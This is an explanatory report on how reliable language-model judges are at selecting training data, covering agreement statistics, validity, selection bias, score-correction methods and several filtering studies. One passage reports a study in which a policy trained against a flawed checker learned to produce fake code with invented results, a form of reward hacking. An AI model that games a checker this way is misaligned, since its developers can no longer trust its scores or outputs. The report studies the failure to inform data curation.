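# How reliable language-model judges are for selecting training data

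## How a model's judgement selects training data, and how errors are measured

A large language model is a program that learns to produce text from examples. These include web pages, questions with answers, and pairs of replies in which one is better than the other. Developers gather many more examples than they want to train on, and many are wrong, repetitive or unsuited to the purpose. They often leave the choice of which to keep to another language model, called a judge, which reads each example and returns a score, a preference or a yes or no. People who do the same work are called annotators. They may be subject experts, students or crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks through an online platform.

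Developers also use judges to grade finished models, and much of the research on how reliable judges are comes from that use. A grading error doesn't change the finished model, but a wrong judgement about a training example changes what the next model learns.

Developers have moved from human annotators to model judges mostly because of cost. An annotator who needs one minute per example would take about 16,700 hours to label a million examples. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the April 2026 list prices of 21 models that can serve as judges, which ranged from $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At those prices, reading a million examples of 500 tokens each costs between $75 and $2,500. A developer can also rewrite the judge's instructions and rerun it on the whole set the same day.

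### Where selection happens

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. Judging a trillion tokens would cost $150,000 with the cheapest judge on that price list and $5 million with the most expensive. Developers therefore tend to have a judge score only a sample, then train a small, cheap model to imitate its scores. This model, called a quality classifier, scores the rest, and developers drop every page that falls below a set threshold. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, notes that researchers share no single definition of data quality, although most mean correctness or cleanness. Wu adds that aggressive filtering can remove rare expressions and specialist knowledge along with low-quality text.

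A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably do what a user asks, so developers next train it on instruction data, which pairs requests with suitable responses. These datasets are small enough for a judge to grade every example, and developers keep the highest-graded examples.

A judge can also label preference pairs, marking which of two responses to a prompt is better. Developers either train the model on these pairs directly or use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single number. If the judge marks the worse response as better, the pair stays in the data and trains the model to prefer the worse response.

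Reinforcement learning selects data by weighting responses rather than deleting them. The model in training, called the policy, writes several responses to the same prompt, and a judge, a reward model or a simple program scores each one. The training algorithm then compares each score with the group's average. If a judge accepts one of four responses, for a reward of 1, and rejects the others, for a reward of 0, the average is 0.25, so training makes the accepted response more probable and the other three less probable. If all four receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

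### What a judge returns

A pointwise score is a number that the judge gives to one example on its own, such as 4 out of 5. It suits large collections because the judge reads each document only once and the developer can rank all of them on one scale. However, the choice of scale affects the result. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had twelve graduate students and six models rate the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Absolute agreement between the average human and average model scores, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

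In a pairwise judgement, the judge reads two responses and picks the better one. This format naturally suits preference pairs, but the number of possible comparisons grows quickly, from six for four responses to 499,500 for a thousand documents. In return, it can distinguish more finely between close candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to score responses to 5,000 prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 distinct values, and two responses to the same prompt tied in 67% of comparisons. Landesberg then compared these scores with direct choices between the two responses in 7,000 pairs. With direct choices, ties fell from 60% to 4%, and the judge captured 61% of the possible gain over random choice, up from 21%.

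Those figures somewhat overstate how well both methods work, since 500 of the pairs set a normal response against a deliberately bad one. In a stricter test, which compared every pair among four responses and counted the tokens spent, pairwise judging did worse than scoring. Its advantage holds for a choice between two responses, but a developer choosing from a larger group has to test whether it still does.

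The remaining form is a verdict to accept or reject. Judges give one when they check an answer against a reference solution or screen for unwanted content. Any pointwise score also becomes a verdict once a developer sets a threshold, so the error statistics for accept-or-reject decisions apply to nearly every filter.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

The usual way to test a judge is to have people label a sample and count how often the two verdicts match. Researchers call that share agreement. Take 100 examples on which a judge and a human have both ruled:

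| | Human accepts | Human rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

The judge and the human agree on 80 acceptances and 5 rejections, an agreement rate of 85%. A judge that accepted everything would also agree with this human 85% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It first asks how often the two would match if their verdicts had nothing to do with each other. The judge accepts 90% of examples and the human 85%, so by chance alone both would accept 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% and both would reject 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, for an expected agreement of 78%. Kappa is the observed agreement beyond that level, divided by the most that was available beyond it:

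κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.32

Here p_o stands for the 85% of verdicts that matched and p_e for the 78% that would match by chance alone. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is the score of the judge that accepts everything. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, describes a case with 80% agreement but a kappa of 0.59. Agreement also depends on the reference used. In another case from the same review, a judge matched at least one expert 83% of the time but the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

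For a developer who wants to filter data, the most useful column in the table is the one for human rejections. The judge kept 10 of the 15 examples that the human rejected. Although the judge agreed with the human on 85% of the examples, filtering reduced the unwanted share only from 15% to 11% (10 of the 90 remaining examples) and removed five good examples.

Kappa cannot show this, because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If the 10 and the 5 in the table were swapped, agreement and kappa would stay the same, but the judge would now pass 5 bad examples and reject 10 good ones, and only 6% of the examples it kept would be unwanted. *Judging the Judges* (2024) also notes that kappa's chance term takes each rater's overall leniency as given, although a test of a judge should detect differences in leniency. A related statistic, Scott's pi, pools the two raters' acceptance rates instead.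 It gives 0.31 in this example, so the choice between the two statistics makes little difference here.

Kappa can also be low despite high agreement when one verdict is very rare. If the human rejects 2 examples in 100 and the judge rejects 2 different ones, they agree on 96% and kappa is slightly below zero. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of rule-breaking by coding agents, found near-zero and negative kappas for several judges and attributed most of them to the scarcity of violations. A low kappa therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the judge is guessing on the whole set. But a filter's job is to catch the rare cases, so a judge that misses both has failed. The better reason to be cautious about a low kappa is that one or two verdicts can change it a lot when it depends on a handful of cases.

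### Scores, ranks and repeated ratings

This form of kappa needs categories, so for scores researchers mostly use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's version, compares only the order in which two raters place the examples. Order is enough when a developer keeps the top tenth of a set, but with a threshold fixed in advance, the scores themselves matter too. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports several statistics together because a judge that is too strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders and still fail papers that they would pass.

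A judge's correlation with reference scores over a whole data set can also overstate how well it chooses among responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, the correlation was 0.47 across all prompts and responses, largely because some prompts drew poor responses from every model and others drew good ones, and the judge's scores reflected that difference. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, and picking the response the judge scored highest out of four achieved only 21% of the gain possible with perfect selection. When Landesberg added deliberately bad responses to the test, the overall correlation rose to 0.82, but the judge's ability to separate the close candidates did not change. The newer GPT-5.2 did much better on a sample of 500 prompts, with a within-prompt correlation of 0.70 and 69% of the possible gain, so the weakness varies greatly between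 judges. A developer who builds preference pairs needs the within-prompt correlation, while the overall correlation is more relevant to a filter that ranks unrelated documents.

Consistency is a judge's agreement with itself when it rates the same example again. It is easy to measure because it needs no annotators, but it is a poor guide to accuracy. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small, older models rate 300 responses three times each from 0 to 100, and compared their scores with the average of nine annotators. Llama-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the annotators' and were 23 points too high on average. The annotators' scores correlated with one another at 0.967, so disagreement among them does not explain the gap. The judge's high scores are still a problem, though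 they are easier to understand because the responses came from a tiny model and were often bad.

Newer judges can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges for position bias, a tendency to prefer a response because it comes first or second. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias, even though its repeat reliability was 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. High reliability doesn't rule out this bias, because a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly consistent.

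Low consistency, however, is a warning, and consistency varies by task. When Li and colleagues compared a judge's scores across their three scales, the scores from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model agreed at 0.94 for sentence similarity and 0.48 for the quality of open-ended answers.

### Validity

Validity is the extent to which a score tracks the property that matters for the training goal. The term comes from measurement theory in psychology and education. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies that theory to judges and stresses that validity is a matter of degree and depends on the context. One component is predictive validity, the extent to which a measurement predicts other things that people can observe. For training data, the obvious thing to predict is the resulting model's performance. A developer can test this by training one model on the examples a judge picked and another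 on a random sample of equal size, then comparing them. Because this is expensive, most studies measure the judge's agreement with humans instead, which tests validity only as far as the humans' labels capture the training goal.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two requirements for a valid judge. It should keep its verdict when an edit preserves the relevant meaning, and change its verdict when a small edit alters that meaning. Human annotators determined the direction in which each edit should move the verdict. Across seven judges and four domains, with all judges set to a comparable level of stability, the judges met the first requirement at a rate of 0.945 and the second at 0.319. They would have passed a test that checked only for unwanted changes of verdict. Their verdicts responded when an edit made a claim broader, but mostly did not when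 an edit made a claim more definite.

A judge that is valid for one purpose may not be valid for another. Norman and colleagues ranked their judges on MT-Bench, which records human preferences between answers, and on JudgeBench, which records whether answers are objectively correct. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B came fifth of 21 on preferences but twentieth on correctness. It might work for selecting a pleasant conversational style, but it would be a bad choice for sorting mathematical solutions.

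### Why selection magnifies error

A judge's scores can contain two kinds of error, noise and bias. Noise makes some scores too high and others too low, with no pattern. Bias shifts scores in a consistent direction, for instance upwards for every long response. Noise nearly vanishes in an average over a thousand examples, but it still affects selection, because a developer who keeps the highest-scoring examples favours those whose errors happened to be positive.

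Animal and plant breeders have long faced the same problem, because they choose parents by an imperfect measurement. Lecture notes from the University of Washington (2023) give their formula for the gain from selection, which multiplies the intensity of selection by the accuracy of the measurement and the spread of the trait. Accuracy here is a correlation, and intensity is how far the chosen group's average score lies above the overall average, in standard deviations. Groen Kennisnet's *from selected proportion to selection intensity* gives an intensity of 1.755 for the top 10%. If the judge's score and the true quality together follow a normal distribution with correlation r, keeping the top 10% by score therefore raises average quality by 1.755 × r standard deviations.

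With a perfect judge the average kept example would be about as good as the 96th percentile of the original set. With r = 0.5 the gain is 0.88 standard deviations, roughly the 81st percentile. That is still a large improvement, and it explains why developers get good results from mediocre judges. Now suppose that the score also correlates at 0.4 with length, and that length has nothing to do with quality. The same formula applies to length, which rises by 1.755 × 0.4 = 0.70 standard deviations. The developer asked for better examples and got better and much longer ones. Stricter selection increases both effects:

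| Share kept | Selection intensity | Rise in quality (r = 0.5) | Rise in length (r = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.798 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 20% | 1.400 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 1.755 | 0.88 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 2.063 | 1.03 | 0.83 |
| 1% | 2.665 | 1.33 | 1.07 |

Averaging more ratings reduces noise but increases the effect of the judge's bias on selection. If the developer averages four ratings whose noise is independent, the top tenth gains 1.18 standard deviations in quality instead of 0.88, but it also gains 0.94 in length instead of 0.70. This happens because all four ratings share the preference for length, so averaging reduces the noise but not the preference. Ratings with independent noise are also hard to get. When a judge repeats its exact score 97% of the time, averaging its ratings removes almost no noise.

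The score also becomes less informative among the examples that survive. In the same model, a correlation of 0.5 across the full set drops to about 0.23 within the top tenth, so the score is much less useful for ranking the kept examples again. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus an independent error. When the error follows a normal distribution, the correlation among the top scorers shrinks towards zero as selection becomes stricter, but very slowly. When extreme errors are much more common than a normal distribution allows, and also more common than extreme quality, the correlation can turn negative, and stricter selection then makes the chosen examples worse. Whether a particular judge makes errors of this kind has to be tested. A judge could, for example, score most examples sensibly but occasionally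 give full marks to gibberish. Such errors would hardly matter at a threshold that keeps half the set, but they might make up most of the top thousandth.

In reinforcement learning, the policy can learn to produce errors, whereas a filter can only choose among those already in the data. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors in an otherwise exact checker of arithmetic answers and trained two language models against it. Random errors mostly slowed learning and left final performance much the same. Systematically rejecting correct answers in one common format had a similar effect, because the policy learned to avoid that format. Systematically accepting wrong answers did more harm. When the checker accepted answers that were only close, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the policy gave by about the fiftieth training step, and improvement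 stalled. When it accepted any response containing the word "python", the policy began writing imitation computer code with invented results, and its real performance fell almost to zero.

The overall error rate at the start of training did not predict which of these would happen. Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and also concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their number. Egashira and colleagues used planted errors and simple sums, so we can infer little about any real judge from the size of the effects. The mechanism is general. When the judge's score keeps rising while true quality falls, researchers call the outcome overoptimisation.

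### Rare defects

Many filters look for something uncommon, such as a wrong label or a dangerous instruction. If 5% of 10,000 examples are bad, a judge that flags 90% of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones will catch 450 of the 500 bad examples, but it will also flag 475 of the 9,500 good ones. Only about 49% of the 925 flagged examples are bad. The 9,075 examples that the developer keeps include the 50 bad ones that the judge missed, or about 0.55%.

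Whether this is a good result depends on the purpose. Removing the flagged examples cuts the share of bad ones to a ninth of what it was and loses 5% of the good data, which is often worthwhile. If annotators check the flagged examples instead, they read 925 rather than 10,000. But a developer who treats the flagged examples as known defects, for instance to train a detector, has a set in which about half of them are actually good. That proportion rises as defects get rarer. If only 1% of the examples were bad, just 15% of those flagged by the same judge would be bad.

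Agreement isn't a useful measure here, because this judge agrees with the truth on 94.75% of examples and a judge that flagged nothing would agree on 95%. Kappa does distinguish the two, at 0.61 for this judge and 0 for the one that flags nothing. But a developer still needs the two underlying rates, sensitivity (the share of bad examples the judge catches) and specificity (the share of good examples it doesn't flag).

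The same two rates make it possible to correct a raw count. The judge in the example flags 9.25% of the set, nearly twice the true share of defects. The correction, which *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) takes from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, is

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0925 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05, the correct value. The two rates normally come from a sample labelled by humans, though some methods estimate a judge's errors without one. The sample has to be large when defects are rare. A developer who asks annotators to check 200 kept examples should expect to find about one bad one, and has a one-in-three chance of finding none.

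When a judge has low sensitivity, a lack of flags is only weak evidence that the data is clean. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined judges that monitor automated transaction agents in commercial use, and estimated that they caught about a fifth of defect patterns. In one part of the study the judge flagged nothing, so the formula had nothing to correct. A developer who saw only that output could not have told whether the data set was clean or full of defects the judge could not recognise.

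## Quality scores for instruction data

AlpaGasus, a 2023 method, filtered instruction data by keeping the examples that ChatGPT scored highest. It kept about 9,000 of the 52,000 examples in Stanford Alpaca, whose responses came from an earlier OpenAI model. Its developers used the scores without correcting them. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) examined how often such scores are wrong and whether developers can correct them without paying annotators. They call their method DS².

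Pang and colleagues pooled 300,000 examples from five datasets, including Alpaca, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B score them all. Each judge scored every example from 1 to 10 for rarity, complexity and informativeness, then gave it an overall score. Pang and colleagues merged the lowest four overall scores into one and the highest two into another, which left a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini spread its scores over the middle of that scale, while the two smaller judges gave a large share of the examples a 3.

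The three criteria do not include correctness. One Alpaca example asks for the largest of five numbers and answers correctly, but it received a low score, presumably because the task is so easy. That score is reasonable under the judge's instructions, but other scores are wrong under any interpretation. GPT-4 gave full marks to a response that denied Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, while a human gave it the lowest mark.

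### Estimating a judge's errors without human labels

Pang and colleagues describe a judge's errors with a score transition matrix. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the judge gives score *j* to an example whose true score is *i*. For examples with a true score of 5, the judge might give a 5 in 80% of cases, a 4 in 15% and a 3 in 5%. A perfect judge's matrix would have 100% along the diagonal and zero elsewhere.

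Filling in this matrix would normally require examples with known true scores. DS² instead uses an assumption borrowed from research on mislabelled images, that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score. It finds the neighbours with a separate model that turns each example into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. DS² also assumes that the judge errs independently on each of the three examples, and that its error rates are the same for every kind of example.

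A judge that only labels examples "good" or "bad" shows how this works. Suppose 40% of examples are truly good, and the judge passes 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. It will label 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 38% of examples good, both members of a neighbouring pair good in 0.4 × 0.8² + 0.6 × 0.1² = 26.2% of cases, and all three members of a trio good in 0.4 × 0.8³ + 0.6 × 0.1³ ≈ 20.5%. A developer can measure these three percentages without knowing any true labels, then solve the three equations to recover the three unknowns, 40%, 80% and 10%. A judge with its labels reversed would produce the same percentages, so the developer must also assume that the judge passes good examples more often than bad ones. With six scores there are more unknowns, but the reasoning is the same.

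Bayes' rule then gives the number of misrated examples. Suppose that 10% of examples truly merit a 5, that the judge rates 80% of those as 5, and that it gives a 5 to 15% of all examples. The share of its fives that are correct is

P(true 5 | rated 5) = P(rated 5 | true 5) × P(true 5) / P(rated 5) = 0.80 × 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.53

so about 47% of the fives are wrong. In a pool of 300,000 that is 21,000 of 45,000.

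The formula estimates how many of the fives are misrated, but not which ones. To find them, DS² ranks the fives by how well each one agrees with its neighbours' scores, treats the 21,000 that agree least as misrated, and gives them the score their neighbours suggest. This tends to lower the scores of good examples, because a rare 5 usually has neighbours rated 3. Pang and colleagues added a confidence limit to reduce this effect, but the corrected data still had fewer high scores and many more threes than before.

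### Neighbours with different true scores

Two examples might both ask for 15% of 500, with one answering "75" and the other "85". Their embeddings are almost identical because they differ by a single digit, but only the first is correct. A judge would be right to score the first high and the second low, but DS² would count the difference in scores as evidence of error, and might lower the correct example's score or raise the wrong one's.

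Pang and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that their judges also score rarity and informativeness, so correctness alone matters less, and that the matrix rests on averages over the whole pool, which can tolerate some violations. Because of the first point, a developer who needs correct answers can't rely on the method. The assumption can also still fail, since neighbours can differ in informativeness too. Two examples in the pool ask what colour Mars is. GPT-4o-mini gave a 2 to the answer "Rusty Red" and a 5 to a full sentence that explains the planet's nickname, and both scores seem fair.

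Pang and colleagues had no true scores, so they could not test the assumption directly. Instead, they measured how far each score lay from its neighbours' scores. The average gap was at most one point in 81% of cases for GPT-4o-mini and 58% for Llama. After correction, these figures rose to 82.5% and 79%. The improvement for Llama is weak evidence, because the correction moves scores towards their neighbours and would have narrowed the gaps even if it made the scores worse.

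The assumption of independent errors fails when a judge is biased. A judge that overrates long responses will often overrate an example's neighbours too, because they tend to be about as long. DS² then treats the agreement between their scores as a sign of accuracy. Like averaging repeated ratings, the correction can reduce noise but not a bias that similar examples share.

### What correction and diversity each added

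After correcting the scores, DS² takes the highest-scoring examples first. Among examples with equal scores, it starts with those far from their neighbours, so that the selected set is more varied.

Pang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples chosen in this way and averaged its results on five benchmarks, which covered factual knowledge, truthfulness, mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the average was 61.4, compared with 57.7 for training on all 300,000 examples and 57.4 for training on 10,000 random ones. The older Llama 2 7B showed no such gain. It averaged between 36.6 and 38.0 with DS², depending on the judge, and 38.0 with the full data, so the only benefit was that training needed a thirtieth of the examples.

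Their rerun of AlpaGasus, which used the same scores but no diversity step, makes it possible to separate the two parts of the method. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Judge | Top scores only | With correction | With diversity | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 58.2 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 58.3 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

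Selecting by raw scores beat random selection by only 0.7 to 1.3 points. The diversity step added 1.1 to 2.8 points, and correction changed the result by −0.4 to +1.4 points.

Some of these differences could easily be due to chance. The mathematics benchmark had only 200 questions, and about nine tenths of the rise from 60.2 to 61.4 came from 11 more correct answers on it. The better evidence for correction is that it raised the average in 15 of 18 comparisons across three judges, three selection methods and two base models. Correction probably helps, but less than variety does.

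With GPT-4o-mini's scores, DS² outperformed human selection on average, but nearly all of the gap came from multilingual question answering. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 50.2 after training on LIMA, a set of 1,000 hand-curated examples, and 54.8 after training on 1,000 examples that DS² chose. The results were 38.3 and 60.5 on multilingual question answering, and the averages on the other four benchmarks were 53.2 and 53.4. With the Llama judge's scores, DS² did slightly worse than LIMA overall, and its truthfulness result was 4.4 against LIMA's 32.1. On LIMA's own test prompts, the 1,000 selected examples also did worse than LIMA, although 10,000 did better.

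### Comparisons with random selection

Random selection is a stronger baseline than it sounds, because it takes almost no computation and keeps the original mix of tasks. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared six selection methods with it on much larger pools than most of the methods' inventors had used. The pools were OpenHermes 2.5, with over a million examples from 16 sources, and the English part of WildChat, with over 440,000 conversations between users and ChatGPT. Xia and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 10,000 examples chosen by each method, and compared the results with those from five random draws of the same size.

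They left out methods that use a strong external judge, AlpaGasus among them, because scoring pools of this size would have cost too much. The nearest to a judge was SelectIT, in which a model rates each example from 1 to 5. SelectIT doesn't just read off the rating. It also uses the probabilities that the model assigns to the other four numbers, and lowers the score when rewording the request changes the result. The averages, in per cent, were:

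| Pool and trained model | Five random draws | SelectIT | Chosen by length | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes, Qwen2 | 57.0–59.3 | 58.0 | 58.2 | 59.7 |
| OpenHermes, Llama 3 | 51.6–54.0 | 51.8 | 56.2 | 57.2 |
| WildChat, Qwen2 | 58.5–59.6 | 58.7 | 58.6 | 61.7 |
| WildChat, Llama 3 | 52.8–54.4 | 51.2 | 55.5 | 54.6 |

SelectIT never beat the best of the five random draws, and in one case it was worse than all five. None of the six methods was significantly better than random selection, but the test could have missed a small gain because it pooled scores from very different benchmarks, and the large gaps between benchmarks can hide small differences between methods. For example, ZIP, which looks for data with little repetition, beat all five random draws on WildChat with both models, but its p-values were 0.31 and 0.36.

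Xia and colleagues concluded that diversity matters more than quality at this scale. To test this, they sorted OpenHermes into clusters of similar examples and took the highest-scoring examples from each. One method, which scores examples by how poorly a model predicts the text, had done very badly when it was choosing a narrow kind of example. With clustering, it improved by 4.9 points with Llama 3 and 3.2 with Qwen2. SelectIT barely changed, so the added variety did not make its ratings more useful.

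Selecting by length within clusters worked better for Llama 3 than any of the six methods, but made no clear difference for Qwen2. This makes a judge's success harder to interpret. Between 60% and 70% of the examples that DS² selected came from WizardLM, which makes up a third of the pool. WizardLM's responses are on average more than twelve times as long as those in Flan, another large part of the pool. Length can't fully explain DS²'s results, since selecting by length alone did worse in the comparison by Pang and colleagues. But a developer who wants to know what a judge adds should compare it with a length filter as well as with a random draw.

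The two studies conflict less than their headline results suggest. Neither found much benefit in selecting the examples with the highest raw scores, and the larger gains in DS² came mostly from its diversity step. Xia and colleagues did not test a strong judge, so it is still unknown whether one would beat random selection in a pool of a million examples.

### Filters checked against known faults

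A judge has more to remove when the data is poor. In *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues had three models of different sizes write questions and answers from contracts, medical abstracts and Wikipedia. They planted faults in about 20% of the examples, then filtered the whole set with two judges. One judge checked the claims in each answer against the source passage, and the other scored general quality without seeing the source.

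The second judge was poor at telling whether an answer was faithful to its source. On a separate benchmark with known labels, it passed only 14% to 45% of the faithful answers, depending on the judge model. It also rejected about 60% of the examples generated by the middle-sized model, though some of those without planted faults may have been bad anyway. Despite this strictness, the two judges together caught only 24% to 42% of the planted faults in instruction quality, compared with over 80% of the contradictions in data from the two larger models.

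Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained a model on the data and scored how closely its answers matched reference answers, from 0 to 1. For data generated by the smallest model, filtering with both judges raised the score from 0.523 to 0.539. For data from the largest, it raised the score from 0.573 to 0.576, which may be chance. Generating the data with the largest model instead of the smallest, without filtering, raised the score about three times as much as the best of these filters.

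Bhushan, Pulivarthi and colleagues (2026), in *DKL*, compared a language-model filter with expert labels. They were cleaning test questions about technical manuals rather than training data, but the task is the same. Llama 3.1 70B rated each question and answer from 1 to 10, and they kept only the pairs that scored 10. Domain experts had labelled 100 of the pairs and found 24 that were vague, incomplete or impossible to understand out of context. The filter removed 17 of those 24, or about 71%. With so few bad pairs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 85%.

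The filter removed 26% of the pairs about one manual and 32% of those about the other. If it removed the labelled pairs at the same rates, it rejected about 29 of the 100, including 12 good ones. The remaining 71 would include 7 bad pairs, so the filter would reduce the bad share from 24% to about 10% but lose roughly a sixth of the good pairs. That is worthwhile for a developer with plenty of data, but it might not be for one with a few hundred expert-written examples.

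### Better scores without better retrieval

A filter's agreement with experts does not show that it improves the data for its purpose. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not*, studied a commercial pipeline that turns recorded talks into questions and answers, with two optional stages. In the first, a model corrects the transcript before another model writes the questions. In the second, a judge scores the finished pairs, a model rewrites those that fail, and the pipeline drops any that fail again. Shin and Kim ran 40 Korean talks on medicine and finance through all four combinations of the stages, and each combination produced about 2,700 pairs.

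Four judges and six domain experts rated 200 sampled pairs from 1 to 5 without knowing which collection each pair came from. Both groups rated the fully refined collection highest and the unrefined one lowest. Using both stages raised the judges' scores by 0.18 points and the experts' by 0.22.

Shin and Kim then gave six small models 115 questions about the talks, along with the three most relevant pairs from one of the collections:

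| | Neither stage | Transcript correction | Judge filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' rating (1–5) | 3.81 | 3.90 | 3.84 | 3.99 |
| Experts' rating (1–5) | 3.36 | 3.46 | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| Accuracy with retrieved pairs | 0.767 | 0.706 | 0.785 | 0.748 |

Without any pairs, the models' accuracy was 0.231, so all four collections were very useful. But the refined collection was no more useful than the raw one, since the difference of 0.020 was within the 0.045 margin that Shin and Kim had set in advance as too small to matter. The share of pairs containing knowledge that two frontier models lacked also stayed about the same, at 36% to 37%.

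The likely reason is that the filter changed mainly the wording of the pairs. It left about two thirds of them untouched, and its instructions prohibited adding new facts. Transcript correction changed much more and lowered accuracy, but Shin and Kim could not determine why accuracy fell, because all the questions were written anew from the corrected text.

Retrieval differs from training because a model can extract a fact from a clumsy answer, but a model trained on clumsy answers may learn to write clumsily. Shin and Kim also ran a small training check with two model families. Training on the refined collection gave results 0.51 percentage points better than training on the raw one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Training on any of the collections slightly lowered performance on multiple-choice tests. They did not test continued pretraining, in which a model learns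 from new text in the same way as in its first stage of training. The study therefore shows that expert-approved gains in quality can leave the usable knowledge in a data set unchanged, but it provides much less evidence about how those gains affect a model's style.

Low scores can also be misleading. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the DS² scoring to the same five datasets, then used GPT-4o-mini to combine and rewrite 123,786 examples with scores of 0 to 2 into 54,888 new ones. Three base models trained on the rewritten examples did better on average than the same models trained on the full set of about 300,000. Some of that improvement may come from what GPT-4o-mini added rather than from the original low-scoring examples, but a developer who deletes everything below the threshold loses both possible benefits.

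### Selection by measured training effect

Some researchers avoid quality scores and instead estimate how training on an example would affect the model. In *Let Training Guide Selection*, Wu, Lakdawala and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to mixtures of real and synthetic data. They argue that faults in synthetic data don't always show in a single example, and that which data helps a model most changes as it learns. A judge's score, if assigned only once before training, doesn't adjust to that change.

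Their method, FROST, uses gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers that describes how the model's error on that example would change with each of its parameters, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. For a small step of size η on a synthetic example,

reduction in error on real data ≈ η × (gradient on real data · gradient on the synthetic example)

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. With a real gradient of (2, 1), a synthetic example with gradient (1, 1) scores 3, so training on it should also reduce the error on real data. One with gradient (−1, 1) scores −1 and should increase it.

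FROST computes this for only part of the model and compares each synthetic example with a running average of real gradients. It keeps a whole batch when the batch's average score is near or moderately above the recent norm. Otherwise it removes the lowest-scoring quarter and any examples with extremely high scores. Wu and colleagues remove these high scorers because batches with very high scores gave better results early in training but worse ones on average. A higher score is therefore not always better, even when it directly estimates training effect.

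In image classification with three sources of synthetic pictures, FROST dropped about a quarter of the synthetic data and raised accuracy by 0.58 to 1.14 percentage points over using all of it. Dropping the same share at random changed accuracy by between −0.12 and 0.29 points. The gain from FROST was 0.9 points for a language model trained to write database queries. In an industrial ad-ranking system, adding all the synthetic data worsened an error measure by 0.211% compared with training on real data alone, while adding the filtered data improved it by 0.096%.

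These results depend on having real data that represents the goal. LESS, an earlier method, selects examples whose gradients resemble those of a chosen target set. Xia and colleagues wanted a general-purpose model but had no data representing that goal, so they used 1,000 random examples from each pool as the target. In three of their four settings, LESS did worse than all five random draws. In the comparison by Pang and colleagues, LESS averaged 58.0, slightly better than random selection and about the same as selection by raw judge scores. It also took 66 hours on a cluster of eight GPUs, while scoring the same pool with a judge took 6.

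## An educational-value filter for web text: FineWeb-Edu

FineWeb, an open collection of English web pages released in 2024, holds 15 trillion tokens, so having a judge score every page would be too expensive. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) therefore had a judge score a small sample and trained a quality classifier on those scores to rate the rest. The pages that passed became FineWeb-Edu, which holds 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of the original.

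### From a prompt to a data set

The judge, Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in teaching schoolchildren. The prompt gives one point for each of five criteria, none of which covers factual accuracy. A page gets one point for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements, and a second for dealing with such a topic, even if only superficially or in a disorganised way. The third point requires coherent text that introduces key concepts from school curricula. The fourth is for material like a textbook chapter, with a "clear and consistent writing style", and the fifth is for outstanding teaching material that is easy to follow.

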